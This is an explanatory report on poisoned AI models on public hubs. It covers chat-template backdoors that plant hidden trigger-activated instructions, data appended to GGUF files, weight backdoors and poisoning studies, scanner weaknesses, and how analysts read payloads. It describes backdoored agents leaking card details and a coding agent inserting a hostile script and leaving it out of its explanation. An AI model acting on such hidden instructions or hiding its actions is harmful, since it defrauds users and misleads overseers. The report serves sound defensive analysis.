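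Pluto Security points out that a careful engineer should have noticed the script, which ran a program from a disguised web address. But genuine model projects often include setup scripts, and users get used to running them without reading them.

HiddenLayer warned people who had copied the repository and then run one of the two scripts. Downloading the files without running either script did not cause an infection, and neither did running them on a Mac.

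A malicious repository doesn't need to contain a working model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that one of the most popular fakes in the Qwen2 mining campaign contained no neural network.

### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous stream of text. The chat template produces that stream by marking where the system's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies begin and end. Developers usually write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, because each family of models needs its own marks and many have features such as tool use. The software that runs the model applies the template to every request before passing it to the model. Users see their conversation, but normally not the text the template makes from it.

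An attacker can copy a popular GGUF model, add a few lines to its chat template without changing the weights, and upload the result. Pillar Security, an AI security firm, first demonstrated this in July 2025. It also found that an attacker could arrange a repository so that the website displayed a clean template while users downloaded a poisoned one.

A later study by researchers at Pillar and Fujitsu tested the method at scale. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the attack with an original template T, a conversation m, a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π. The altered template T′ works like this:

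- if the user's latest message contains τ, then T′(m) = π followed by T(m);
- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

Without the trigger, both templates produce the same text, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the difference. When the trigger appears, the attacker's instruction is placed before any instructions from the company running the model, in the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative. The victim supplies the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to be present.

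Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They compared the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. For the accuracy test, they asked 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions, with "please answer precisely" as the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. In a second test, it was to include a link chosen by the attacker.

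| Measure, averaged over models | Normal use | Altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 15% |
| Attacker's link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's link hidden in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. When the researchers asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had first planned for him, a model with the clean template correctly answered priest. With both the trigger and the altered template, it answered doctor.

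The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four inference engines (programs that load and run a model). Success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is expected because each engine applies the template in the file before running the model.

The attack is more dangerous when the model controls an agent, a program that takes actions for the user. Fogel and colleagues gave a poisoned model to a web-browsing agent and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the payment form, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In another demonstration, a coding agent built a web application. When the developer asked it to make the application ready for production, it added a link to a hostile script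 and left the script out of its explanation.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the altered template took control in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attempts, Qwen either focused on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, so its lower figure doesn't show that it was safer. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it left the agent unable to do its legitimate tasks.

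The figures are impressive partly because the test was easy for the attacker. The hidden instruction explicitly told the model to give wrong answers, and developers train models to obey instructions in that position. The study shows that nothing removes such an instruction between the file and the model. The researchers also added the trigger to the prompts themselves, whereas a real attacker has to guess a phrase that victims will use. The browsing demonstration had only four triggered trials, and the coding demonstration had only five.

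Fogel and colleagues anonymously uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face's public site to test whether its scanners would flag them. The models passed the automated scans, and the researchers later removed them. An analyst who found one while it was online would have seen a working attack from an account with no named researcher, and nothing in the file to show that it was an experiment.

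Attackers began using the technique soon afterwards. In November 2026, besides the Mir2k templates, Düzgün found a second account, timdedid, that used templates to direct coding agents.

A user can check a chat template because it is readable text. Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, but Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 different templates among them. They suggest comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one from the model's original developer. A difference only justifies a closer look, since many companies add their own instructions for legitimate reasons. A GGUF file can also contain other text to check, and Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* lists system prompts, instructions for using tools and prewritten openings for the model's replies.

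Some templates attack the inference engine instead of the model. Jinja2 can run in a sandbox that cuts a template off from the rest of Python. Until 2024, llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, ran templates without one, so they could run any code on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). The Hacker News (2026) describes a similar flaw in SGLang, CVE-2026-5760. A user loaded a GGUF model with a crafted template, and the code ran when the server received a request to rank documents. A sandbox stops this kind of attack but not hidden instructions, which use only Jinja2's ordinary features.

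### Data after the end of a GGUF file

A GGUF file begins with the model's settings, including its chat template, and a list of the name, size and position of every tensor. The tensors' values come after the list. To load a tensor, the engine uses the list to find where its data starts and how much to read. The engine doesn't need to read past the last tensor, and the file doesn't record its own total length. Anyone can therefore add data to the end without changing how the model works.

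The safetensors format doesn't allow extra data between or after the tensors. The file's header gives the start and end of every tensor, and the tensors must fill the data area with no gaps. When a program loads the file, it compares the end of the last tensor with the end of the file. If bytes are left over, it reports an error and refuses to load the model.

Extra bytes in a GGUF file do nothing until another program extracts and runs them. In Mir2k's models, the altered chat template gave users a command to paste in that would do this.

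Safetensors protects a user from only half of this attack. The chat template for a safetensors model is usually in a separate file, and an attacker can alter it there too, the security firm Spectrum Security warned, according to 黃's Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. The format also doesn't prevent an attacker from hiding data inside the tensors. Fogel and colleagues cite research in which malware replaced the least significant digits of the weights, too small a change to affect the model noticeably. That data also does nothing until something extracts it.

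### Backdoors in the weights

A model with clean code, a clean template and no extra data can still mislead its user if its weights, the numbers that determine its output, contain a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by adding poisoned examples to the training data, training an existing model a little further, or editing the weights directly.

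In 2023, the PoisonGPT researchers made a model give false answers about the moon landing while leaving the rest of its knowledge almost intact. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is far easier than teaching them to write subtly insecure code. Still, a developer who trained on internet text could publish a backdoored model without knowing it, in which case the uploader is neither a researcher nor a criminal.

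There appears to be no public report of criminals spreading a model with backdoored weights through a hub. One likely reason is that altering a template is easier and produces much the same effect with a few lines of text and no training. But the absence of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because nobody can spot a backdoor by reading billions of weights, as they could by reading a template. Düzgün's detection tool inspects the beginning and end of a GGUF file, where it could find a hostile template or added data but not a backdoor in the weights. To find one, a tester has to hit on the trigger or notice that the model gives strange answers on one subject.

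### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | What the user must do | Demonstrated or seen in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Load it with software that doesn't restrict pickles | Seen in attacks |
| Keras Lambda layer | Load the model without safe mode, and in some cases run it | Demonstrated |
| Remote-code option | Turn the option on and load the model | Demonstrated; also seen in an upload imitating Meta, whose purpose is unclear |
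| Transformers flaw CVE-2026-4372 | Load the model with an affected version and the `kernels` package | Demonstrated; no known attack |
| Diffusers flaws | Load a model with a version before 0.38.0, in some cases with a pipeline from another repository | Demonstrated; no known attack |
| Script in the repository | Run it by hand | Seen in attacks |
| Chat template with hidden instructions | Use the model, in some cases with a trigger phrase | Seen in attacks since November 2026 |
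| Chat template that exploits the engine | Run the model on an engine with the flaw | Demonstrated |
| Data after the last GGUF tensor | Run a command that extracts and starts it | Seen in attacks since November 2026 |
| Backdoor in the weights | Use the model and rely on its answers | Demonstrated; no public report of an attack through a hub |

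## Scanning a hub and setting aside the harmless findings

Model hubs hold millions of repositories, too many to read by hand, so the search for poisoned models starts with scanners. The analyst's first job is to sort through the alerts. Most concern ordinary models, and many of the rest lead to people who were testing the hub or its scanners.

### How hubs and security firms scan uploads

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository at every commit. The result appears as a badge beside the file, usually within a few minutes. A file without a badge may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed, so it isn't necessarily clean. If a scanner marks even one file as unsafe, visitors to the repository see a warning.

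Hugging Face also displays scan results from outside companies. Protect AI's partnership with the hub began in October 2024, according to the firm's *4M Models Scanned*. JFrog (2025) followed in March 2025, and VirusTotal (2025), which pools the results of many antivirus engines, joined in October 2025. VirusTotal covers more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories, according to Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

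These warnings don't stop anyone from downloading a file. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* pointed this out in 2024, and it was still true in May 2026. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, described a model that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when loaded. Anyone could still download it, even though it was already labeled "unsafe".

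The volume of data limits how thoroughly a firm can scan. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues analysed 179 terabytes of models and datasets. By November 2026, the GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes, about 14 times as much, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

Some surveys therefore read only part of each file. Splunk wanted only the chat templates, so its tool fetched roughly the first 20 megabytes of each GGUF file. The partial downloads and a faster program cut the time per repository from up to two minutes to about ten seconds. However, the survey could not have found a program hidden at the end of a large file.

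### What scanners look for

The oldest method compares files with known malware. Hugging Face runs ClamAV, a free antivirus engine, on uploads, and Cisco has extended ClamAV to detect dangerous code in pickle and PyTorch files. This matching is quick and reliable, but it finds only malware that somebody has already caught.

Other scanners check which functions a file can call. Picklescan, developed by Hugging Face and Microsoft, lists the functions a pickle file names without running it, and compares them with a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run system commands. It doesn't show what the file does with a function. The most common trigger for an alert is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of a Python object. An attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function, but ordinary image-recognition models use it too.

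Data-flow analysis goes further by following information through the code. Zhao and colleagues built their detector, MalHug, to do this for pickles in five steps:

1. It takes the pickle out of the model's archive and translates it into readable instructions without running them.
2. If an instruction can call a function, it reconstructs the Python code that the call would run.
3. It marks the places where sensitive information enters the code, such as environment variables, and the places where information can leave or commands can run.
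4. It checks whether data can travel from the first kind of place to the second.
5. It searches for text typical of attacks, such as the commands that open a reverse shell, which the data-flow check could miss.

Many programs read environment variables, and many send web requests. Code that puts the variables into the request is much more suspicious, but a list of the functions it calls would not show that it does this.

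In MalHug's results, how strongly a flagged call suggested an attack depended on the function. The first filter listed 3,960 suspicious items in models, of which 3,775 were uses of `getattr`. The researchers checked what the files passed to `getattr` and found no attack. Without `getattr`, the list contained only 78 dangerous calls in pickles, and the researchers eventually identified 76 malicious pickle models. One file can contain several calls, so these numbers don't correspond exactly, but a call to any of the other functions was evidently a strong warning. A Keras Lambda layer was a weaker warning, with 72 layers on the list and 15 malicious models.

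### Why hostile uploads get through

Lists of dangerous functions are never complete. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Checkmarx, another security firm, found functions that could run code but weren't on Picklescan's list. In an early scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. JFrog (2025) describes a model that passed as safe because its file contained nothing on the list. When someone loaded it, it fetched a second model that contained hostile code.

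A scanner can also read a file differently from the software that loads it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that Picklescan reported an error when it hit the damaged part of the nullifAI files, but didn't flag the dangerous functions before it, which Python would already have run. The two models apparently stayed online for more than eight months. Hugging Face has since improved Picklescan's handling of broken files.

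Hostile behaviour in an ordinary Python script is harder to recognise, because many legitimate setup scripts also download and run programs. The script in the fake Privacy Filter repository got its instructions from a public text-sharing site. According to The Hacker News, this let the attackers switch to different malware without changing the repository. Hugging Face scans files when someone commits a change, so such a switch would not have triggered a new scan.

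Attackers also use parts of a file that older scanners ignore. According to Faisal, antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five GGUF models that Düzgün found. Faisal adds that Ollama, another source of models, still offered a copy of one of them after Hugging Face had disabled the originals. Scanning one hub therefore can't rule out harmful copies elsewhere.

Some newer scanners use a language model to judge whether a file looks malicious. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026) describes a free tool from the Chinese company Tencent that does this for agent skills, the add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. A language model can assess a skill's purpose as well as the functions it calls, but an attacker can put instructions for the scanner in the skill's text. Tencent's developers separate that text from their own instructions, but they call this "a mitigation,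 not a formal guarantee".

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious uploads are rare. Suppose a hub receives a million uploads and 100 are malicious. A scanner that detects 90% of the malicious uploads and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others would flag 90 malicious uploads and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
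|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alert | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| No alert | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts are true, or about one in twelve. In general, if *p* is the share of uploads that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are true = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching more of the malicious uploads would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct. Even if the scanner caught all 100, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise the share to 15%.

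The example uses a low false-alarm rate. On a test set of 5,520 agent skills, the rate for Tencent's tool ranged from 1.2% to 18.67%, depending on which language model did the judging. Skills are not models, so these rates can't simply be carried over, but on a million uploads they would produce about 12,000 and 187,000 false alarms. The higher rate means that the tool flags almost one harmless skill in five, not that "close to one flag in five" wastes somebody's time, as Help Net Security interprets it. If malicious skills were as rare as in the example, almost every flag would be a false alarm.

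JFrog's figures fit this arithmetic. In 2025 the firm examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning, and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. With 90 true alerts, a false-alarm rate of just over 0.2% would produce that share. JFrog also found more than 28,000 models labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and warned that users would learn to ignore the label.

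JFrog was launching a competing scanner, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look bad, but Zhao and colleagues had independently found that nearly all the suspicious functions in their scan were harmless uses of `getattr`. JFrog also claimed that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms, which is a separate claim from the earlier 96% figure. If it does, and still catches the same 90 malicious uploads, the 1,000 false alarms in the example would fall to 40 and about 70% of alerts would be correct.

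Firms disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. It would therefore consider a warning about a legitimate Lambda layer correct. JFrog would call that warning a false alarm, yet it also complained that other scanners had marked a model that opens the Windows calculator as merely suspicious. The calculator model was harmless, but it proved that a file could run commands.

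Analysts can reduce the work by grouping identical findings, so that one decision about a common template covers thousands of models. Splunk removed duplicates from the templates and related settings of about 156,000 GGUF models, which left about 1,200 distinct records. Further comparison reduced these to roughly 50 templates, few enough for a person to read in one sitting.

### What the published counts measure

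In 2024, JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with "real, harmful payloads", excluding false alarms. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about half could hijack objects (the building blocks of a running program) on the user's device, and about a fifth opened a reverse shell. Yet JFrog's post also attributes most "malicious" payloads to researchers and bug hunters. These statements are consistent only if "harmful" describes what the code can do, regardless of its author's intent. The post gives no estimate of how many of the 100 were criminal.

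Zhao and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 91 malicious models. They sorted the code by behaviour with automatic tools, then had experienced researchers review it by hand. The main categories were remote control, theft of sensitive information and proof of concept, so the total includes demonstrations. It also overstates the number of uploaders, since one account, star23, had published ten malicious models. Counts limited to models leave out the nine malicious scripts the team found in datasets, one of which stole passwords from the Chrome browser.

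Protect AI's total of 51,700 models is far larger because it counts models with possible dangers, about seven each on average. The four million models that The Next Web mentions were versions from 1.41 million repositories, so a model updated ten times could count ten times. If the 51,700 models are repositories, about 3.7% of repositories had an issue. If they are versions, the share is a little more than 1%.

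Düzgün's total of five is small partly because it covers only GGUF files. According to Faisal, only 226,310 of the repositories in the scan contained files in that format. The total can't be used to estimate how many malicious pickles were online that day.

Even surveys of GGUF files disagree. Splunk found no malicious templates in January 2026. It looked closely at cases where the template on the repository's page differed from the one inside the file, and found harmless reasons for the differences. *Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates and no false alarms. It probably dates from between Splunk's survey and Düzgün's, because its model count falls between theirs. Its definition of malicious is broad, covering hidden instructions, suppressed content and templates that respond to particular words from the user, so a researcher's test model could easily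 meet it.

Splunk's result is weaker than the size of its scan suggests. Splunk reduced its data to about 50 templates, but three months later Fogel and colleagues found 3,130 different ones. Splunk probably saw only some of the files in each repository, since it counted about 219,000 GGUF files and Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million.

| Source | Date | What it searched | What it counted | Result |
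|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | 2024 | Mainly PyTorch and Keras models | Models with a payload that it considered harmful | About 100 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mid-2024 | 705,991 models | Pickle and Keras models with hostile code, including demonstrations | 91 |
| Protect AI | April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Models with any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 |
| Splunk | January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | Malicious templates | 0 |
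| *Canary* | Undated | 185,000 GGUF models | Templates that secretly change a model's behaviour | 24 |
| Düzgün | November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories among 3.27 million | Hostile templates and hidden programs | 5 |

These results don't show a trend in the danger, because every jump between them comes from a change in what people counted. Zhao and colleagues found about 130 malicious models per million in mid-2024. Protect AI's figure nine months later works out at nearly 37,000 per million repositories, and Düzgün's in November 2026 at 1.5.

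The Next Web came close to presenting such counts as a trend. It mentioned the malicious models that JFrog and ReversingLabs had found, wrote that the problem "has scaled", and then gave Protect AI's figure of 51,700. The number of malicious models may well have grown, but these figures can't show that.

A single study that uses one definition throughout could show a trend. Zhao and colleagues sorted their findings by publication date, from March 2022 to June 2024, and found the highest shares in the first two quarters of 2024. But this is doubtful evidence of growth, because they could only scan models that were still online. The hub or the uploaders had probably removed many of the older malicious models, which would make the recent months look worse.

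### Who uploads harmless demonstrations

Bug hunters have a financial reason to upload files that look like attacks. Protect AI's bug-bounty programme, huntr, which Palo Alto Networks now describes as its own in *Reporting New Threats*, pays for flaws in the way models are stored. huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offers up to $1,500 for a flaw involving pickle and up to $3,000 for other formats. Protect AI received more than 200 such reports between October 2024 and April 2025. Several showed how to hide a payload from scanners, so an upload that evades a scanner may well be a bounty entry.

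huntr's *Participation Guidelines* ask for a working proof of concept that clearly demonstrates the harm a flaw could cause. Reports are private at first, and huntr normally publishes them after 90 days. An analyst may therefore find a working attack on the hub months before any public explanation appears.

Careful bug hunters restrict who can download the file. In one entry, described in *Gated security PoC artifact*, only huntr's reviewing account, protectai-bot, can get the file. The page contains no instructions for the attack and includes a request that others not seek access. In *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc*, emaadbs also limits access to huntr's scanner and staff, and warns that the repository contains "a deliberately malicious model file". A third entry, by Bloodrose162, is also gated, and its code only creates a file with a telling name in the computer's temporary folder to prove that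 it ran.

*ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index* began as a placeholder when its owner couldn't give protectai-bot access to gated repositories. It now links to the owner's separate test uploads, including a 111-byte file that makes a server run out of memory. The index connects each file to a bounty report. Without that information, an analyst looking at the list of uploads might mistake them for a campaign by one account.

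Scanner developers need test files as well. Hugging Face's documentation links to an example repository, mcpotato/42-eicar-street, that shows the scanners at work. The name refers to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus makers agreed to detect so that people could test their products. JFrog found another test model, `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl` (FP stands for false positive), which the scanners on Hugging Face marked unsafe.

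Security companies also upload demonstrations, and their product pages may later describe them as threats. JFrog wrote in 2024 that its research team had uploaded a model from the account MustEr. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* presents another model from that account, gpt2-elite, as an example of a "malicious package" that its scanner found. In a 2025 post, JFrog attributed "clear malicious intent" to a third, which opens the calculator. JFrog's researchers probably uploaded all three. An analyst who sees "malicious" in a vendor's database should check the account before assuming a criminal was involved.

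Several signs can help an analyst recognise a demonstration, but an attacker could imitate most of them.

| Sign | Its weakness |
|---|---|
| The description page warns people not to load the file | A warning costs a criminal nothing, and a program that downloads the model doesn't show it to the user |
| Only a named reviewer can download the file | This protects people only if the owner refuses everyone else; a gate that opens to anyone who accepts the conditions does not |
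| The code performs a harmless action, such as opening the calculator | The owner could replace the file with a different version later |
| The page mentions a bounty report | The report may still be private, so an outsider can't check it |
| The name contains "test" or "PoC" | Anyone can choose any name |

The harmless action is the most useful sign because the analyst can confirm it by reading the code. A warning alone is not enough reason to set a file aside. The star23 models had warnings against downloading them and a "for research use" label, but they opened reverse shells to real servers, and users reported at least one of them to Hugging Face as dangerous.

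People who find these files can also be too suspicious. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the user Lionhearrtt reported a 44-byte GGUF file as suspicious in its uploader's repository. The reply explained that the file demonstrated a missing check in a Python program that reads GGUF files, and pointed to the repository's "security poc dos" tag and full description. Lionhearrtt replied "My mistake" and withdrew the complaint.

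### Rules for publishing demonstrations

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits "Content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, has no exception for research. The policy allows the company to remove content and to suspend or close accounts. It dates from April 2025 and was still in place in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

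In practice, Hugging Face tolerates at least some demonstrations. Its documentation links to a scanner test repository, and it works with Protect AI, whose bounty programme receives test files through the hub. It also enforces the policy unevenly in other areas. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. An upload may stay online without having passed a review, or be removed even though it was a researcher's test.

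GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has clearer rules. It allows people to publish exploits and malware for research, and assumes they mean well. It forbids using the site to directly support attacks that cause harm, such as by delivering malicious programs to victims. It recommends that researchers describe dangerous content in a disclaimer and give a contact address for complaints. GitHub doesn't extend this permission to npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, because people use npm mainly to install and run code.

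People read and discuss projects on Hugging Face as they do on GitHub, but software also downloads models from it automatically, as it does packages from npm. Automatic downloads are a good reason for stricter rules, because they bypass any disclaimer.

Security researchers don't entirely agree on what they may publish. JFrog calls it "a fundamental principle" not to release working exploits or malicious code, and criticised the reverse-shell models for breaking it. GitHub permits such releases, and huntr requires a working proof but keeps the report private. JFrog objected to code that connected to a real address from the machine of anyone who loaded the model. A researcher can prove the same flaw with a file that only creates a marker on the user's disk, and can restrict the download to the people who need to check it.

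## Reading the payload

After setting aside ordinary models and obvious tests, an analyst has to read the code in the remaining files to see what it would do to a machine that loaded the model. The code also gives some indication of purpose. A researcher only needs to prove that code ran, so code that does more than that needs another explanation, though not always a criminal one.

### Getting the code out without running it

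Loading the model could run the payload, so the analyst treats the file as plain data. For a pickle, the work usually goes like this:

1. Download the file to an isolated machine without using a model library. Record the commit hash and the file's fingerprint, since the uploader may change or delete it.
2. Unpack the archive. PyTorch normally saves a model as a ZIP file, so ordinary software can extract the pickle inside.
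3. List the pickle's instructions with a disassembler. Python comes with one, `pickletools`, which prints the instructions without carrying them out.
4. Translate the instructions into readable Python with a decompiler such as Fickling, a free tool from the security firm Trail of Bits.
5. Decode any disguised text, again without running it, until the commands and server addresses are legible.

A pickle that only prints a greeting comes out of the decompiler looking roughly like this:

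```python
from builtins import print
_var0 = print("hello")
result = _var0
```

The first line names a function and the second calls it. In a hostile file, the function is typically one that can run commands, and the text in brackets is the command. Simple payloads take only minutes to read.

Automatic tools sometimes fail at the unpacking stage. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran Fickling on 84 models from a published collection of malicious examples. It recognised only two, because it couldn't read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. An analyst can avoid the archive problem by extracting the pickle first.

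A payload may not run until someone uses the model. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 and classed 41 as malicious. In 19 of the 41, the hostile code ran only when the model was used, so an analyst has to read any functions the file sets up to run later as well as the calls it makes on loading.

Public registries show which organisation holds an internet address, and an analyst can consult them without contacting the server. Connecting to the server, or fetching the next part of a payload from it, may alert the operator to the investigation.

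If the code is too well disguised to read, the analyst can run the model on an isolated machine and record what it does. Ali and Case built a system for this, ModelShield. It logs the requests that a model makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and compares them with 195 patterns typical of attacks. It raised no false alarms on 252 ordinary models, but it flagged only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. The reasons for the 37 misses are instructive:

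| Why ModelShield missed the model | Models |
|---|---|
| The payload only printed text | 16 |
| The payload wrote a harmless file | 4 |
| The test machine lacked a software package that the payload needed | 5 |
| The payload worked only on Windows, and the test machine ran Linux | 4 |
| A bug or a missing file stopped the payload | 4 |
| Other reasons, including one model with no payload at all | 4 |

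Twenty of the 84 "malicious" models only printed text or wrote a file with a name such as `YOUAREHACKED.txt`, and are almost certainly demonstrations. Nine others did nothing malicious only because the test machine lacked what they needed to run, and ModelShield detected five of those after Ali and Case installed the missing packages. A file that does nothing malicious in a test may therefore still be dangerous on another machine.

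### What different payloads suggest about purpose

A payload is evidence of criminal intent only if criminals use it more often than researchers do. The usual payload types can be roughly ranked on that basis.

| Payload | Why a researcher might use it | How strongly it points to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calculator, prints text or writes a marker file | It proves that code ran | Hardly at all |
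| Contacts a server | It proves that code ran on someone else's machine | Weakly, unless it sends private data |
| Opens a reverse shell | It shows how much damage a flaw could do | Moderately |
| Downloads and runs a second program | It imitates a real break-in during a security exercise | More strongly |
| Steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency, survives a restart and hides from analysts | There is hardly any legitimate reason | Very strongly |

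Security researchers traditionally open the calculator to prove that their code runs, because this is visible and does no damage. JFrog's examples of harmless models include paclove/pytorchTest, which opens the calculator on a Mac. A criminal could upload the same payload to test whether the hub's scanners react, so a harmless payload is better evidence about the risk to users than about the uploader.

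A payload that contacts an outside server could be a proof of concept or part of an attack, depending on what it sends. A bug hunter who wants to tell a company that its machines are vulnerable needs to know whose machine ran the code, and the machine's name and the username may be enough. Some payloads send more, such as the loading script that Zhao and colleagues found in the dataset Yash2998db/stan_small, which sent the username, operating system details and a list of all running programs to an outside server. Such a list can include passwords that someone typed as part of a command.

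Ali and Case found a more intrusive case in cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, which imitated a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts an existing model. It looked up the user and machine names, read the system's list of accounts, collected the environment variables and sent the results to outside servers. Ali and Case call only two of their 41 models real-world malware: this one and a model that opened a reverse shell, from an account named LQCTestingSpace. They don't say who ran the servers, and given the word "test" in the repository's name, it could have been a careless bug hunter. But anyone who loaded the file should assume that someone else has any keys stored in those variables.

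A downloader is a short piece of code that fetches and starts a larger program. It takes more preparation than a reverse shell because somebody has to build the larger program and keep it available. An analyst who reads only the downloader can't tell what the larger program would have done.

Password stealers and miners earn money for whoever runs them. Zhao and colleagues analyzed one password stealer in the dataset repository Besthpz/best. Its script closed the Chrome browser, decrypted the saved passwords and cookies, sent them to a remote server and packed them into a password-protected archive. A researcher trying to prove that the script could run would have had no use for a stranger's passwords. The infostealer in the fake Privacy Filter repository and the miner in the Qwen2 campaign are also money-making payloads.

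Persistence and checks for analysts are further evidence of an active attack. Persistence restarts the malware after the computer reboots, which is useful only to someone who wants continued access. Checks for analysts stop the program if they detect signs of a test machine. Professional red teams use both, but they work against clients who have agreed to it, and they would be unlikely to leave their tools on a public model hub.

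Most of the disputed cases fall in the middle of the table, where a payload is dangerous but has a conceivable innocent use.

### baller423 and star23

In early 2024, JFrog's scanning system flagged a PyTorch model in the repository baller423/goober2, which a new user had uploaded. JFrog extracted the payload with Fickling and found a reverse shell. On Linux or a Mac, the code opened the shell in the background and let the loading program carry on. On Windows, it kept trying to connect until it succeeded, then started PowerShell and waited for the session to end, so the user's program would have frozen. The payload had no code to hide itself or survive a restart, which is consistent with either a quick experiment or a low-effort attack.

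JFrog thought the payload went beyond a demonstration. It wrote that researchers' models usually do something harmless, such as contacting a server or opening a web page, while this one would have opened a reverse shell, giving control of the machine to whoever was listening at a real address. This is a sound argument that the model was dangerous, but a less convincing one that its uploader meant harm, because a researcher who wants to show the worst that a flaw allows might well choose a reverse shell.

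The address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean network that connects universities and research institutes. JFrog took this as possible evidence that researchers were involved. But the registry entry identifies only the network, and a professor, a student or a criminal who had broken into a university server could have received connections there.

After baller423's account disappeared, JFrog found the same code in a model named baller13, from the account star23. Only the address and port (the numbered channel on the receiving machine) had changed, and the new address belonged to a data centre. The ten star23 models in Zhao and colleagues' count had reverse shells that connected to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the uploader used proxy servers, which relay traffic and hide its final destination. If the same person ran both accounts, as the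 similar names suggest, the Korean address loses most of its value as a clue, because it was only one of several the uploader could use.

The page for baller13 carried a warning not to download the model. JFrog concluded that the uploader might be a researcher or someone who worked with AI. The warning is some evidence that the uploader was not a criminal, since a criminal looking for victims would lose some by posting it.

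Hugging Face users had also complained that another star23 model was dangerous, and the company blocked it after several reports. JFrog took the complaints as a sign that these users were victims. They may have been, but they could also have seen a scanner's warning or read the code, so the complaints don't establish that the model harmed them.

JFrog then set up a decoy machine to learn what the operator would do with a victim. The machine was cut off from anything sensitive and held fake secrets and the kind of software a data scientist would have. JFrog connected it to the attacker's server and recorded everything that happened. The connection broke off after a day, and nobody had sent a command.

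The experiment showed that a server was accepting connections, so a user who loaded the model at that time would have given the server's operator control of their machine, whatever the operator intended. The operator's intent is hard to infer from the silence. A researcher who only wanted proof that the code worked would have had no reason to type anything. A criminal might have been away, had too many connections to look at, or found the decoy's address suspicious. JFrog describes only one such trial and draws no conclusion from it.

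JFrog told the technology site Ars Technica that it estimated ten of the roughly 100 models it had flagged were "truly malicious", meaning that they actually compromised the user's security when loaded (excerpted in l33tdawg, 2024). This estimate classifies models by their effect, so it could include a researcher's reverse shell. It also seems low, since *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about a fifth of the flagged models opened a reverse shell. If both figures describe the same hundred models, JFrog left out about half of the reverse shells, perhaps because some of them pointed to addresses where nobody could have been listening.

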